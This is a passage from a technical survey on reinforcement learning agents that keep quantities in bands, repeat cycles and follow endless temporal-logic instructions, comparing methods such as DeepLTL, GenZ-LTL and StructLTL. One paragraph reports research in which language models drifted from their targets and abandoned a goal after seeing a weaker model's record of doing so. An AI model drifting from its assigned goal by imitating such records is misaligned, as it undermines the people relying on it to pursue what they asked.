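This drive is 0 at levels 4, 5 and 6, so the agent is free to move within the band. But it gets no immediate reward for moving from the edge to the middle, where it would be safer. It has to learn that the edge is dangerous from the times it later leaves the band.

Ávila Pires and colleagues apply their one-sided and two-sided penalties to the total reward an agent collects over a whole run, plus a starting balance. In one example, each apple is worth 1 and the agent starts with a balance of −3, so the best policy is to collect exactly three apples. This is a one-time goal about a total, although the paper presents the same mathematics as a form of homeostatic regulation. Their reward matches Keramati and Gutkin's exactly when there is no discounting, in which case only the first and last drives count.

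### Several needs at once

An agent often has to regulate several quantities with one set of actions. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal is 2 units short of water and 4 units short of food, one unit of water lowers its drive by about 0.5 and one unit of food lowers it by about 6.6. The animal therefore addresses the larger shortage first. If the drive were simply the sum of the two shortages, one unit of either would lower it by 1, and the animal would have no reason to prefer food.

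A large need also reduces the reward for meeting a smaller one. If the animal is 3 units short of water and has enough food, one unit of water gives a reward of 5. If it is also 3 units short of food, the reward falls to 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with experiments in which hunger suppresses other motives.

Sometimes an agent has to move one quantity away from its set point to do better overall. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps fight an infection. An agent that always took the largest immediate reduction in drive would avoid the fever, but one that maximizes the discounted sum of these reductions can accept it if the later benefit outweighs the early harm.

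The same foresight lets an agent act before a deviation occurs. Rats that receive alcohol after a signal gradually learn to resist the drop in body temperature it causes. When the signal comes without the alcohol, their temperature rises above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation where the agent could start warming itself at the signal. Warming moved the temperature away from the set point at first, but made the total deviation smaller once the alcohol took effect. A thermostat that responds only to the current temperature can't warm in advance.

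### Experiments with learned homeostatic agents

In Keramati and Gutkin's simplest simulation, an agent could raise or lower one quantity by one unit at a time. The quantity began 30 units from the set point, and the agent knew nothing about the effects of its actions. Over a million steps, the quantity never went more than 40 units from the set point. The agent's early random moves seldom took it far in one direction, and each move away from the set point made the agent less likely to repeat that move. This is encouraging for learning without resets, but the simulation had no outside disturbances, and no single action could move the quantity far.

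Later agents use neural networks and have much harder tasks. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learn to move their whole bodies because they have to fetch food, as well as tests on real robots. They also describe a design in which a separate learner for each need competes to choose the next action. This design learned more efficiently than a single learner in complex environments.

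*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) combines a set point with hard limits. In one task, an agent's energy fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 when it ate. The set point was 0, the drive was the squared energy level, and the episode ended if the energy left the range from −1 to 1. The agent's partner had the same limits and could eat only if the agent brought it food.

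In a simpler version of the task, where energy was either high or low, agents that regulated only their own energy rarely passed food to the partner, and their episodes stayed short. Letting them observe the partner's energy made no difference. When the agent's drive also included half of its partner's drive, the agent fed its partner and both survived for long periods. Agents that could also observe the partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it, instead of passing it constantly.

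The formula for a finished episode helps explain why the selfish agents didn't learn to share to avoid an early end. If the partner starves while the agent is well fed, the agent is scored as if it stayed well fed forever. The early end doesn't lower its score, so a quantity the agent is supposed to regulate has to be part of its drive.

Another of their tasks shows why the kernel matters for set points too. In an open field, an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move. Its energy was still within the permitted range, but it couldn't recover unless its partner fed it. For an agent on its own, states with energy between −1 and −0.7 are therefore outside the kernel.

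Researchers have also given homeostatic tasks to language models, which were not pretrained to reach states and so provide only indirect evidence about goal-conditioned agents. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each. Both mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often kept both near their targets for a while and then kept increasing one of them, in one run to more than 10,000 units above a target of 100. This lost them reward, and they did it possibly because they had begun to copy their own earlier actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In a simulated trading task, newer models kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after seeing a record of a weaker model doing so. Newer models also differed in how well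 they survived in a company's simulation, which Donmez (2026) describes in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents died out within a week. That simulation involved much more than regulating a quantity, so it is weak evidence about homeostasis.

### A set point as the goal

The homeostatic agents above learned to keep quantities near fixed set points. A goal-conditioned agent could instead receive the set point as its goal, because the reward depends only on the current state, the next state and the set point. A training program could then recalculate the reward for any set point, much as hindsight relabelling does for ordinary goals.

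In the first section, a clumsy agent took the tank through levels 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. With a set point of 5 and a squared drive, the four steps earn 5, 0, 3 and 1. The relabelled copy therefore provides information at almost every step, whereas the usual reward comes only on arrival. But if the copy ends when the tank reaches level 5, the goal is absorbing again, and the copy contains no example of staying there.

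A band could also serve as a goal if the agent received its lower and upper limits as two numbers. The clumsy episode never left the range from 2 to 5, so a program could relabel it as a successful example of staying within that band for four steps. Relabelling a whole stretch of experience would give the agent examples of staying, which relabelling a single state can't do. But the examples would be only as long as the recorded stretch, and four steps inside a band don't show that the agent could stay there for a fifth.

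## Periodic behaviour

The tank's owner also wants the level to go from 0 to 10 and back every 20 steps. No single level can satisfy this request, because a cycle is a series of states in a certain order, each at a certain time.

In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that build long behaviors out of shorter skills, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that the subgoals used in a method called skill chaining don't naturally describe continuing tasks, such as repeating a periodic motion. In skill chaining, the agent first learns to reach the final goal from nearby states, then learns a second skill that reaches those nearby states, and so on back to the start. It learns where each skill works by sorting its attempts into successes and failures, so every subgoal has to be something that a state either satisfies or doesn't.

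If a goal-conditioned agent's environment has a finite number of states and no randomness, and its policy always takes the same action for the same state and goal, the agent eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses this fact to diagnose agents that never reach their goal. It treats the goal as absorbing and counts every loop that misses it as a failure.

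These loops can't include the same state twice in one lap, because the agent would do the same thing after both visits. The tank's level moves by at most one unit per step, so in a loop it can only stay the same or alternate between two neighboring values. If the agent sees only the level and a fixed goal, it can't produce the 20-step cycle.

### Cycles around a goal that cannot be held

An occupancy objective does produce a cycle when the agent can't stay at its goal. With the jammed valve, for example, the best policy brings the level back to 5 every second step. If each visit lasts one step and the agent returns every n steps, the value of starting at the goal is

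1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ)

If an agent receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches its goal, starting now and repeating every n steps, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.9, this is 5.26 for n = 2 and 1.14 for n = 20. A smaller n always gives a higher total, so the agent returns to the goal as quickly as it can. If the shortest cycle takes two steps, an owner who wanted a level to pass 5 once every 20 steps would get ten visits in that time instead. Changing the discount factor wouldn't help, because no value of γ favors the slower cycle.

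The shortest return time depends on the machine and its surroundings. On a circular track of 20 sections, a train that can't stop or reverse passes its station every 20 steps. Adding five sections increases the period to 25, although the goal is the same.

A restriction on the controls can make a cycle unavoidable. In *Charge-Balanced Control of Linear Systems* (2026), the control inputs in each block of h steps must add up to zero. The paper proves that such a system can't hold any nonzero target, provided that no nonzero state would stay constant without control. For example, suppose a quantity halves at every step and the controller alternately adds 3 and subtracts 3. The quantity can then alternate between 2 and −2. It is at a target of 2 half the time, but its average is 0, as it must be for any repeating orbit under this restriction. The paper therefore looks for good orbits instead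 of trying to hold a target. Their period is h, which is set by the restriction, not the target.

### A corridor with two ends

A corridor has three cells in a row, A, C and B, and the agent has to keep going back and forth between A and B.

| Step | Position | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | right |
| 1 | C | right |
| 2 | B | left |
| 3 | C | left |

At C, the agent has to go right on one pass and left on the next. A policy whose only inputs are the position and one fixed goal gets the same input both times, so it can't do both, even with more training or a larger network. The agent alternates between C and B if the policy always goes right at C, or between C and A if it always goes left.

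Choosing at random helps only a little. If the agent tosses a coin at C, it takes four steps on average to cross the corridor instead of two, and the chance of ten correct crossings in a row is 1 in 1,024. In a longer corridor, where the ends are ten steps apart and the agent tosses a coin at every cell in between, crossing takes 100 steps on average instead of 10.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling) describes a cart that collects a load at one end of a corridor and delivers it to the other. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, but it needs only one bit of memory to track which way to drive. It sets the bit to 1 at the unloading end and drives right while the bit is 1. At the loading end, it clears the bit to 0 and drives left. The task is a single round trip, but the cart sets the bit again when it returns to the unloading end, so the same rule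 would keep it going back and forth indefinitely.

An agent can learn when to change the bit. Peshkin and colleagues added one action that sets it and another that clears it. Each change then takes a step, so a four-step round trip would take six. The agent could instead change the bit while moving, but this doubles the number of actions to choose from.

In the three-cell corridor, remembering the previous position would work as well as one bit of memory. But in the loading task, all the cells between the ends look the same, so after a few steps the agent's recent observations are the same whichever way it is travelling. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) found that a memory of a fixed number of recent observations did worse on this task than methods that choose what to store. The paper's agent learned to update its memory only at the ends of the corridor.

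Memory makes the round trip possible, but the objective also has to reward it. An agent with memory whose goal is A will still stay there if it can. Rewarding the agent for being at either end isn't enough, because an agent that has to keep moving earns just as much by alternating between A and C. The loading task avoids this by rewarding the cart only when it reaches the unloading end with a load.

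### Clocks

A clock that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again also works. The agent goes right at 0 and 1 and left at 2 and 3. The clock and the bit differ when something goes wrong, such as the cart stalling for a step. With the bit, the cart completes the round trip one step late, while with only the clock it stays on time but may turn around before it reaches the end.

The agent therefore uses the bit to keep events in order and the clock to keep the period. One bit would be enough for the tank's 20-step cycle, because filling to 10 and then draining to 0 takes exactly 20 steps if the tank doesn't leak. If the owner wanted a 60-step cycle, the agent would also have to count steps. To run a pump for one minute in every hour, an agent has to distinguish 60 minutes, which takes six bits.

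*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies tasks with a known schedule of phases, such as daily traffic. If the schedule repeats, standard reinforcement learning works once the agent is told the current phase and the number of steps since the phase began, because its input then contains everything it needs to choose an action. The total number of steps since the start also contains this information, but it never repeats, so the agent can't reuse what it learned in earlier cycles.

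A designer could also train a separate policy for each phase, for example one for filling and one for draining. Loussouarn and colleagues prove that a single policy that knows the phase can do anything the separate ones can. In practice, separate policies may learn better when phases are long and there is enough data for each. But a policy trained on only one phase may leave the system in a bad state for the next phase.

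The clock's length also matters. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes an agent that moves along a line of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the cell's color, which isn't enough to identify the right action. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew its position would score 10. The table gives the best scores for agents that see the color and a clock.

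| Steps before the clock restarts | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 (no clock) | 4.02 |
| 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.81 |
| 9 | 9.61 |
| 10 | 8.81 |

A four-step clock does worse than a three-step one because it can't reproduce a pattern that repeats every three steps. A longer clock is certain to do at least as well as a shorter one only if its length is a multiple of the shorter clock's. A 20-step clock can therefore time a 10-step cycle, but by itself it can't time a 15-step one.

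Neural networks with a recurrent memory, which they update at every step, can learn to keep time. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that agents with such networks settled into cycles in which their surroundings and memory repeated together. The agents quickly returned to the same cycle after an outside disturbance. A finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of memory states as events occur, can handle more complicated instructions.

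### Gaits and schedules

Many of a robot's cycles need no extra memory because the position and velocity of its body already indicate where it is in the cycle. A swinging leg has the same angle each time it passes through vertical, but its velocity is opposite on the forward and backward swings, so an agent that observes both angles and velocities can tell the two moments apart. Similarly, a cart that could observe its direction of motion at C could go back and forth without a memory bit.

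A schedule is different because the physical state doesn't show the time. A full tank looks the same 5 minutes after a pump has run as 55 minutes after. An agent needs memory or a clock whenever two moments in a cycle look the same but require different actions. A robot that has to wave every ten seconds and stand still in between has the same problem, because its body looks the same two seconds after a wave as eight seconds after.

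A gait can also develop when the goal doesn't specify a cycle. A simulated cheetah that has to maintain a given speed repeats its leg movements because each leg has to come forward before it can push again. The period of this cycle results from training.

### Learning movements with a chosen period

In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to repeat a movement with a period the user can set. The policy receives the current state and a whole number L, and its behavior should repeat every 2L steps. The policy has no clock, so it relies on the robot's posture and velocity to track its place in the cycle.

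The method trains the policy together with a second network, the *encoder*, which turns each state into a point in a space of three or six dimensions. The encoder learns to place the states of a movement around a circle of diameter L. Its objective pushes states that are L steps apart as far from each other as possible, within two limits:

distance between states L steps apart ≤ L

distance between consecutive states ≤ L sin(π/2L)

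Another term keeps the circle centered on the origin. With L = 20, states 20 steps apart can be at most 20 units from each other, and consecutive states at most 1.57. To reach the opposite side of the circle in 20 steps, the path has to turn by 9° in the same direction at every step, so it returns to its starting point after 40 steps. Park and colleagues prove that the encoder's objective is highest exactly when the points form a regular polygon with 2L sides.

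The policy's reward at each step is

exp(−10Δ²)

where Δ is the difference between the distance moved in the encoder's space and the ideal distance, L sin(π/2L). A perfect step earns 1, a step that is 0.1 too long or too short earns 0.90, and standing still with L = 20 earns almost nothing. The policy can therefore learn from single steps without waiting for a full cycle. But the reward measures only the length of each step, so it depends on the encoder to make the path circular. The circle also guarantees only that the encoded point repeats, and two different postures could share a point.

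Because different robots can manage different periods, the program adjusts the range of L during training. It starts with one value and regularly tests the policy at both ends of the range. It extends an end by 1 if the average reward there is above 90% of the maximum, and reverses an earlier extension if the average is below 40%. L never goes below 5, which corresponds to a period of ten steps.

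Park and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and a humanoid. They also rewarded forward movement, because the periodic reward doesn't encourage a robot to go anywhere. With L = 20, the ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended. Changing L during an episode changed the period too. But training episodes lasted only 200 or 400 steps, so these results don't show that the robots could keep a movement going indefinitely.

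The researchers compared Periodic Skill Discovery with four other methods that learn skills without being given a task. DIAYN and DADS are designed to find skills with distinguishable effects. CSD and METRA, which measure distance differently, are designed to find skills that take the robot far from where it started. The researchers ran 16 skills from each method and calculated the strongest frequencies in their movements. Periodic Skill Discovery produced a wide range of frequencies, while CSD and METRA tended to stay within narrow ranges. DIAYN and DADS often produced movements that were static or partly random.

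They then trained a second policy to choose L every ten steps, without changing the skills. In one test, HalfCheetah and Walker2D had to jump over unevenly spaced hurdles, with seven on HalfCheetah's course and nine on Walker2D's. In another, they had to keep moving as the friction of their feet changed. The table gives average scores and their spread over ten runs.

| Task | Best earlier method | Periodic Skill Discovery |
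|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, hurdles | METRA, 1.9 ± 0.8 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| Walker2D, hurdles | CSD, 4.1 ± 1.3 | 5.4 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | METRA, 30.1 ± 13.1 | 43.4 ± 19.1 |
| Walker2D, friction | CSD, 5.3 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 1.7 |

The new method had the highest average on all four tasks, although the spreads overlap on three. These results show that adjustable timing is useful, but they provide little evidence about repetition, because the second policy could change the period before the robot had completed a cycle.

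The method also worked when Ant and HalfCheetah had only camera images. A single image doesn't show velocity, so the researchers gave the agent three consecutive images at a time as a short memory. Three images wouldn't be enough for a schedule in which nothing changes for long periods. The method also couldn't produce the tank's 20-step cycle from the water level alone, because the encoder would place level 5 at one point on the circle, and the cycle needs two, one for filling and one for draining.

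A user can choose the period but not the movement. A 40-step cycle could be a trot or a series of hops, and both would have the same L. Combining the method with METRA lets the user also set the direction of travel, separately from the period. Adding the two rewards together failed because METRA rewards fast movement, so all the skills ended up with the same short period. To fix this, the researchers gave each method's encoder the other method's setting as an extra input.

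*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2026) gives skills a clearer meaning by starting from recorded movements. It assigns each recording its own direction in an encoded space, then trains the agent to imitate the recordings and find related behaviors. A user could request a movement by choosing its recording, but someone has to supply the recording first.

### Moving the goal

An owner can also get a cycle from an ordinary goal-conditioned agent by changing its goal over time. In the corridor, the owner sets the goal to B until the agent arrives, then to A, and so on. The agent then has different inputs on its two passes through C, so it can go right on one and left on the other without a memory bit.

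Changing the goal on a schedule can produce a cycle even if the agent hasn't learned to stay at its goals. For the 20-step cycle, the tank's owner could set the goal to 10 for ten steps and then to 0 for ten steps. The agent would reach each goal just as the owner switched to the other. In a 60-step cycle, with 30 steps for each goal, the agent would have to stay at each level for 20 steps after arriving, which a first-arrival objective doesn't teach.

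An agent trained on fixed goals may also behave as though its current goal will last. For example, an agent that has learned to stop at every goal may brake at each marker when its owner sends it around a track by setting one marker after another. An agent trained only to arrive quickly would have no reason to brake, so it might run better laps unless it approached the markers too fast to turn.

For finer control, the owner can supply a *reference motion*, a recording that gives a target for every moment. *BeJEPA* tested this with a simulated humanoid and 20-second recordings of human movement. The agent's objective rewards it for being close to its current goal in the future but doesn't specify when to arrive. On one collection of recordings, the humanoid's joints lagged behind the reference by 94.8 milliseconds on average, or about five control steps. Adding a planner that predicts the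 next few states, compares each with the reference for that moment and adjusts the humanoid's actions cut the lag to 21.2 milliseconds. On a second collection, the lag fell from 97.2 to 51.0 milliseconds.

A constant lag delays a cycle without changing its period. The delay hardly matters for a pump that runs once an hour, but it could matter for a robot that has to work in time with another machine.

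The owner could make a movement continue indefinitely by looping the recording, as long as the last pose led smoothly into the first. Small errors in position could still build up with each repetition. *BeJEPA* addresses this by including the robot's position and heading in the room in each goal. In one demonstration, a real humanoid robot followed a series of goals that had it kneel, move forward and turn, then return to its starting mark on the floor.

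## Combining reaching skills into lasting instructions

An owner can make an agent repeat a cycle by switching its goal back and forth, but then the owner has to decide when to make each switch. If the owner writes the whole instruction in a formal language, a program can determine when to switch. The program turns the endless instruction into an endless series of short tasks, in each of which the agent must reach one thing and avoid others.

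### Writing an endless instruction

Instructions are usually written in *linear temporal logic*, which Alshiekh and colleagues used for their hot-water tank. It starts from labels, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the level is 5". Operators describe when the labels must hold, mainly F for "eventually" and G for "always". The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Request to the tank | Formula | The formula holds if |
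|---|---|---|
| Reach level 5 | F five | the level is 5 at some step |
| Keep the level between 4 and 6 | G band | the level is in the band at every step |
| Settle at 5 | F G five | from some step on, the level is always 5 |
| Fill and empty again and again | G F full ∧ G F empty | the level is 10 infinitely often and 0 infinitely often |

The last two formulas are weaker than they look. "Eventually forever" allows any number of lapses, as long as they eventually stop. "Again and again" sets no limit on the gaps, so a tank that fills after 20 steps, then after 200, then after 2,000, and so on still satisfies it. No finite record can disprove either formula, though one can disprove an "always" formula.

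The owner can also fix the period with a third operator, X, which means "at the next step". Writing X¹⁰ for ten steps later, the 20-step cycle of a tank that starts empty is

G((empty → X¹⁰ full) ∧ (full → X¹⁰ empty))

The experiments below test whether agents visit things in the right order. None of them sets a period in this way or tests whether agents arrive on time.

### An automaton that tracks progress

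A program can translate any such formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the current labels at each step and moves between states accordingly. Some states are *accepting*. A sequence of labels satisfies the formula if it can take the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often.

Suppose a robot drives around a walled floor with colored zones, and its instruction is to visit blue and green again and again and never enter yellow:

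G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬yellow

Here ¬ means "not". If the zones don't overlap, an automaton with four states is enough.

| Automaton state | The robot must reach | It must avoid | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting for blue | blue | yellow | blue leads to state 2 |
| 2. Waiting for green | green | yellow | green leads to state 3 |
| 3. Lap complete (accepting) | nothing in particular | yellow | the next step leads to state 1, or to 2 if the robot is in blue |
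| 4. Failed | – | – | no way out |

The automaton starts in state 1, so the robot's first task is to reach blue without touching yellow. If the robot crosses green on the way, the automaton stays in state 1. When the robot enters blue, the automaton moves to state 2 and the task becomes reaching green without touching yellow. Entering green completes a lap, and at the next step the robot is heading for blue again. If the robot ever enters yellow, the automaton moves to state 4 and can never accept again.

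The endless instruction has become a loop of two reach-avoid tasks. The automaton's state records which zone comes next, which provides the memory needed to alternate between them. The robot never has to stay anywhere, so an agent trained only to arrive quickly is well suited to this kind of instruction.

For "eventually forever" instructions, no label marks the end of the last lapse, so the methods below that handle this explicitly let the agent declare it. For "settle at 5", the automaton stays in its first state until the agent takes a special action, called a *jump*, which moves the automaton to an accepting state without taking a step in the world. From then on, any level other than 5 leads to failure.

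### Counting laps instead of steps

An obvious way to train the agent is to give it a reward of 1 each time the automaton visits an accepting state. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, explain why this can select the wrong policy when the reward has an ordinary discount factor. In their example, one action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step and never fails. Another leads to a loop that visits one at every step, but with a 1% chance that the agent ends up in a dead end instead. With γ = 0.9, the values are

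1/(1 − γ²) = 5.26 for the safe loop

0.99/(1 − γ) = 9.9 for the risky loop

The agent picks the risky loop because that loop yields rewards faster, although the instruction includes nothing about speed. It makes this choice for every discount factor above about 0.01.

*Eventual discounting*, which Jackermeier and Abate take from Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), corrects this by discounting at each accepting visit instead of at each step. The first accepting visit is worth γ, the second γ², and so on, however long the agent takes between them. Any run that satisfies the formula is therefore worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9. The safe loop scores 9 and the risky one 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, so the agent chooses the safe loop.

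Jackermeier and Abate extend an earlier guarantee for this method from one instruction to many. They compare the policy that maximizes the new score with the policy most likely to satisfy the instructions. The difference in their probability of success is at most

2 ln(1/γ) × O

where O is the average number of accepting visits in runs that end up failing, under whichever policy makes this number largest. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the difference is at most 0.10. With O = 50, the bound is about 1, which is no guarantee at all. The bound is therefore weakest when agents complete many laps before they fail. Raising γ to 0.9999 brings it down to 0.01 for O = 50, but a discount factor so close to 1 usually makes learning harder.

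Eventual discounting also doesn't reward speed, so a robot that takes a million steps per lap scores the same as one that takes a hundred. Jackermeier and Abate wanted efficient agents, so they used ordinary discounting in their experiments, and their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the agents they tested. They left eventual discounting for later work.

### Four ways to follow the loop

GCRL-LTL (2023) was the first method to handle endless instructions that an agent had not seen in training. In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Qiu, Mao and Zhu trained an ordinary goal-conditioned agent to reach single labels, such as a color. A planner then searches the automaton for a path to an accepting state and a loop back to it. Each move has a weight of −ln V, where V is the agent's learned value for that move, roughly its chance of success.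 Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to work.

Qiu and colleagues' planner can't evaluate a loop over endless laps, so it evaluates five. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of reaching its loop and an 80% chance of completing each lap, while another has chances of 50% and 95%. The first plan is more likely to succeed for one lap (72% against 48%), but the planner would choose the second because it is more likely to succeed for five (39% against 29%).

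GCRL-LTL handles avoidance as a late correction, after the planner has chosen a route without considering the danger of entering yellow. The value that measures how easily the agent could reach yellow also indicates this danger. When it rises above a threshold, such as 0.85, the agent combines a move toward its goal with a move away from yellow.

DeepLTL gives the agent a sequence of upcoming tasks, including what to avoid in each. During training, the agent receives a random sequence, and the episode ends when it completes the sequence, earning 1, or enters something forbidden, earning −1. When a user supplies an instruction, a program lists the possible ways into an accepting loop, and the agent follows the one with the highest value. Knowing the whole sequence lets an agent that must reach blue and then green choose the blue zone closest to green.

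A penalty of −1 still allows the agent to trade safety for speed. Suppose γ = 0.998, the value Jackermeier and Abate used for their colored zones, and a quick route takes 100 steps but has a 5% chance of entering yellow halfway. The quick route is worth 0.95 × 0.819 − 0.05 × 0.905 = 0.73, and a safe route of 200 steps is worth 0.67, so the agent takes the quick one. A 5% risk may be acceptable once, but a robot that takes it on every lap has only a 36% chance of completing 20 laps.

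*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) changed both of these features. Its method, GenZ-LTL, gives the agent only its current task and treats avoidance as a hard constraint. A safety signal h is 1 in a forbidden state and −1 elsewhere, and a second value function estimates the highest h the agent will encounter. Training adjusts a separate penalty weight for each state to push this maximum below 0. As in Chenevert and colleagues' method, many safe steps can't make up for one violation.

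GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes. The robot has a distance sensor for each color, and GenZ-LTL combines their readings into one for what to reach and one for what to avoid. The agent can then handle a new color without more training, because the color matters only as something to reach or avoid.

GenZ-LTL uses a timeout to handle impossible tasks. If the instruction is to reach magenta or a place where blue and green overlap, and no such overlap exists, the agent could search for it forever. With the timeout, the agent gives up on a task that takes longer than the slowest success in training, plus a margin, and tries an alternative.

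*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, February 2026) introduced StructLTL, the most recent of the four methods. StructLTL returns to sequences but describes each task more compactly. In a world with labels a, b, c and d, DeepLTL might have to list four acceptable combinations (a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both b and d), while StructLTL can use the single formula "a and not c". An attention mechanism controls how much each later task affects the agent's view of the current one, giving more weight to tasks that come sooner.

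### How long the agents kept going

In the first comparison, on a floor with eight zones in four colors, Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL agent completed 4.2 laps between blue and green per episode, while GCRL-LTL completed 3.1. When told to reach blue and stay there forever, DeepLTL remained there for an average of 563 steps after its jump, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL.

Guo and colleagues ran a harder test with episodes ten times as long as those in training, which meant 10,000 steps for the colored zones. The table gives the average number of laps, or of steps in the zone, and the share of runs in which the robot entered a forbidden zone.

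| Instruction | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green again and again, never yellow or magenta | 30 laps, 37% violations | 30 laps, 39% violations | 55 laps, 7% violations |
| Blue, yellow and green again and again, never magenta | 15 laps, 40% violations | 16 laps, 38% violations | 33 laps, 3% violations |
| Eventually yellow forever, never another color | 5,584 steps, 14% violations | 7,337 steps, 13% violations | 8,136 steps, 3% violations |

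The averages for laps and steps exclude runs with a violation. The two older methods' averages therefore cover only about 60% of their lap runs, so their real disadvantage may be larger.

GenZ-LTL's hard constraint reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. If violations occurred at a steady rate, the 7% in the first row would mean about half of all robots enter a forbidden zone within 100,000 steps. But the zones are in different places in each run, so robots with easy layouts could go far longer without entering one.

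In 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues compared three of the methods over 1,000 steps. They also tested a version of GenZ-LTL without the combined sensor readings, because designers can't always combine sensor readings.

| Instruction | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | GenZ-LTL, separate readings | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and yellow again and again | 2.2 laps | 4.4 laps | 2.0 laps | 3.1 laps |
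| Eventually red forever | 563 steps | 412 steps | 43 steps | 646 steps |
| Eventually purple forever, never yellow | 546 steps | 407 steps | 33 steps | 651 steps |

GenZ-LTL was the fastest at going around, and StructLTL was the best at staying in one region. In a simulated warehouse, where the robot could carry crates and vases, StructLTL kept the robot in one region for 881 of 1,000 steps. When the robot also had to hold a vase there and avoid crates and another region, the figure fell to 351. On that same instruction, DeepLTL achieved 219 steps and GenZ-LTL with separate readings achieved 14.

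### "Forever" still needs a skill that stays

An automaton can specify that the agent must remain in red, but it doesn't give the agent the ability to do so. After the jump, the loop repeats a single task forever, which is to be in red at the next step and nowhere else. An agent trained only to reach goals has not practised this task.

Jackermeier and Abate therefore added sequences of this kind to DeepLTL's training. In the 2026 work, the agent first has to hold a label for 30 consecutive steps and later for 60. It stayed in red for 646 steps on average, about ten times the longest stay it practised. Similarly, the humanoid that trained on stays of 32 steps stood at its goal for hundreds of steps.

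GenZ-LTL's training gives the agent no practice at staying at a target. As soon as the agent completes a task, the program draws a new one, and the new target can't be a label that is already true. The agent is therefore in yellow with yellow as its target only at the moment it arrives. This may explain why its results vary so much. In Guo and colleagues' own test, it stayed in yellow for about 81% of the episode. In the 2026 comparison, it stayed in red for only 41%, and for 4% when given separate sensor readings. The tests differ in several ways, including how they count steps, so the 81% and 41% figures aren't directly comparable.

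The jump introduces another way to fail. Jackermeier and Abate allow it only when the required label already holds, so an agent cannot commit while it is still outside the zone. But a cart that jumps while crossing its target at 4 metres per second will leave a moment later, and the automaton then moves to its failed state. The cart could still satisfy the instruction by turning around, stopping in the target and staying there, but the program would have to restart the automaton to give it that chance.

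### Arriving badly placed for the next task

A chain of reaching skills works only if each skill ends in a state from which the next can succeed. Suppose the cart reaches its target at 4 metres per second and must then turn back without entering a forbidden area that starts 3 metres beyond the target. It needs 8 metres to stop at that speed, so it will enter the forbidden area even though it completed the first task.

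Jackermeier and colleagues tested this problem with a floor on which all the green zones disappear once the robot enters purple, so a robot that has to visit both colors must go to green first. GenZ-LTL, which considers one task at a time, succeeded in 51% of runs, about what it would get by choosing the order at random. DeepLTL succeeded in 90% and StructLTL in 95%. On a longer instruction with the same trap, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 13% of runs, DeepLTL in 47% and StructLTL in 81%.

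Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tasks greedily can miss a solution that exists, but they argue for it because agents trained on sequences have trouble with sequences longer than those in training. In their tests on finite instructions with long chains, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time and DeepLTL 87%. Endless instructions can cause the same difficulty. For example, the program repeats a loop through three colors twice, which gives DeepLTL six tasks to consider. Its training sequences for the colored zones had at most two tasks, not counting the practice at staying.

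Looking ahead seems to matter most when how an agent reaches one goal can spoil a later task. On the ordinary lap of red, green and yellow, where no arrival does lasting harm, GenZ-LTL completed more laps than either method that looks ahead. A bad arrival that only wastes time reduces the number of laps per hour, but if it carries even a small risk of failure, the agent faces that risk again on every lap.

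Guo and colleagues' training also omits the hardest cases, because the program never draws a new task that the agent's current position already violates. A user's instruction can still create such a case. If the blue and green regions overlap, an instruction to reach blue and avoid green from the next step on can fail because the robot entered blue on the side that overlaps green.

### Labels and timeouts over a long run

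All four methods need to know which labels are true at every step. In a simulation, the program can look this up, but a real robot would need a detector. Jackermeier and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and of earlier ones.

Detector errors can have lasting effects because the automaton's state depends on past detections. If the detector misses a visit to green, the robot only has to visit it again. If it wrongly reports yellow once, the automaton enters a failed state that it can't leave. With one such error in every 100,000 steps, the automaton would almost certainly record a failure within a million steps, even if the robot had never touched yellow.

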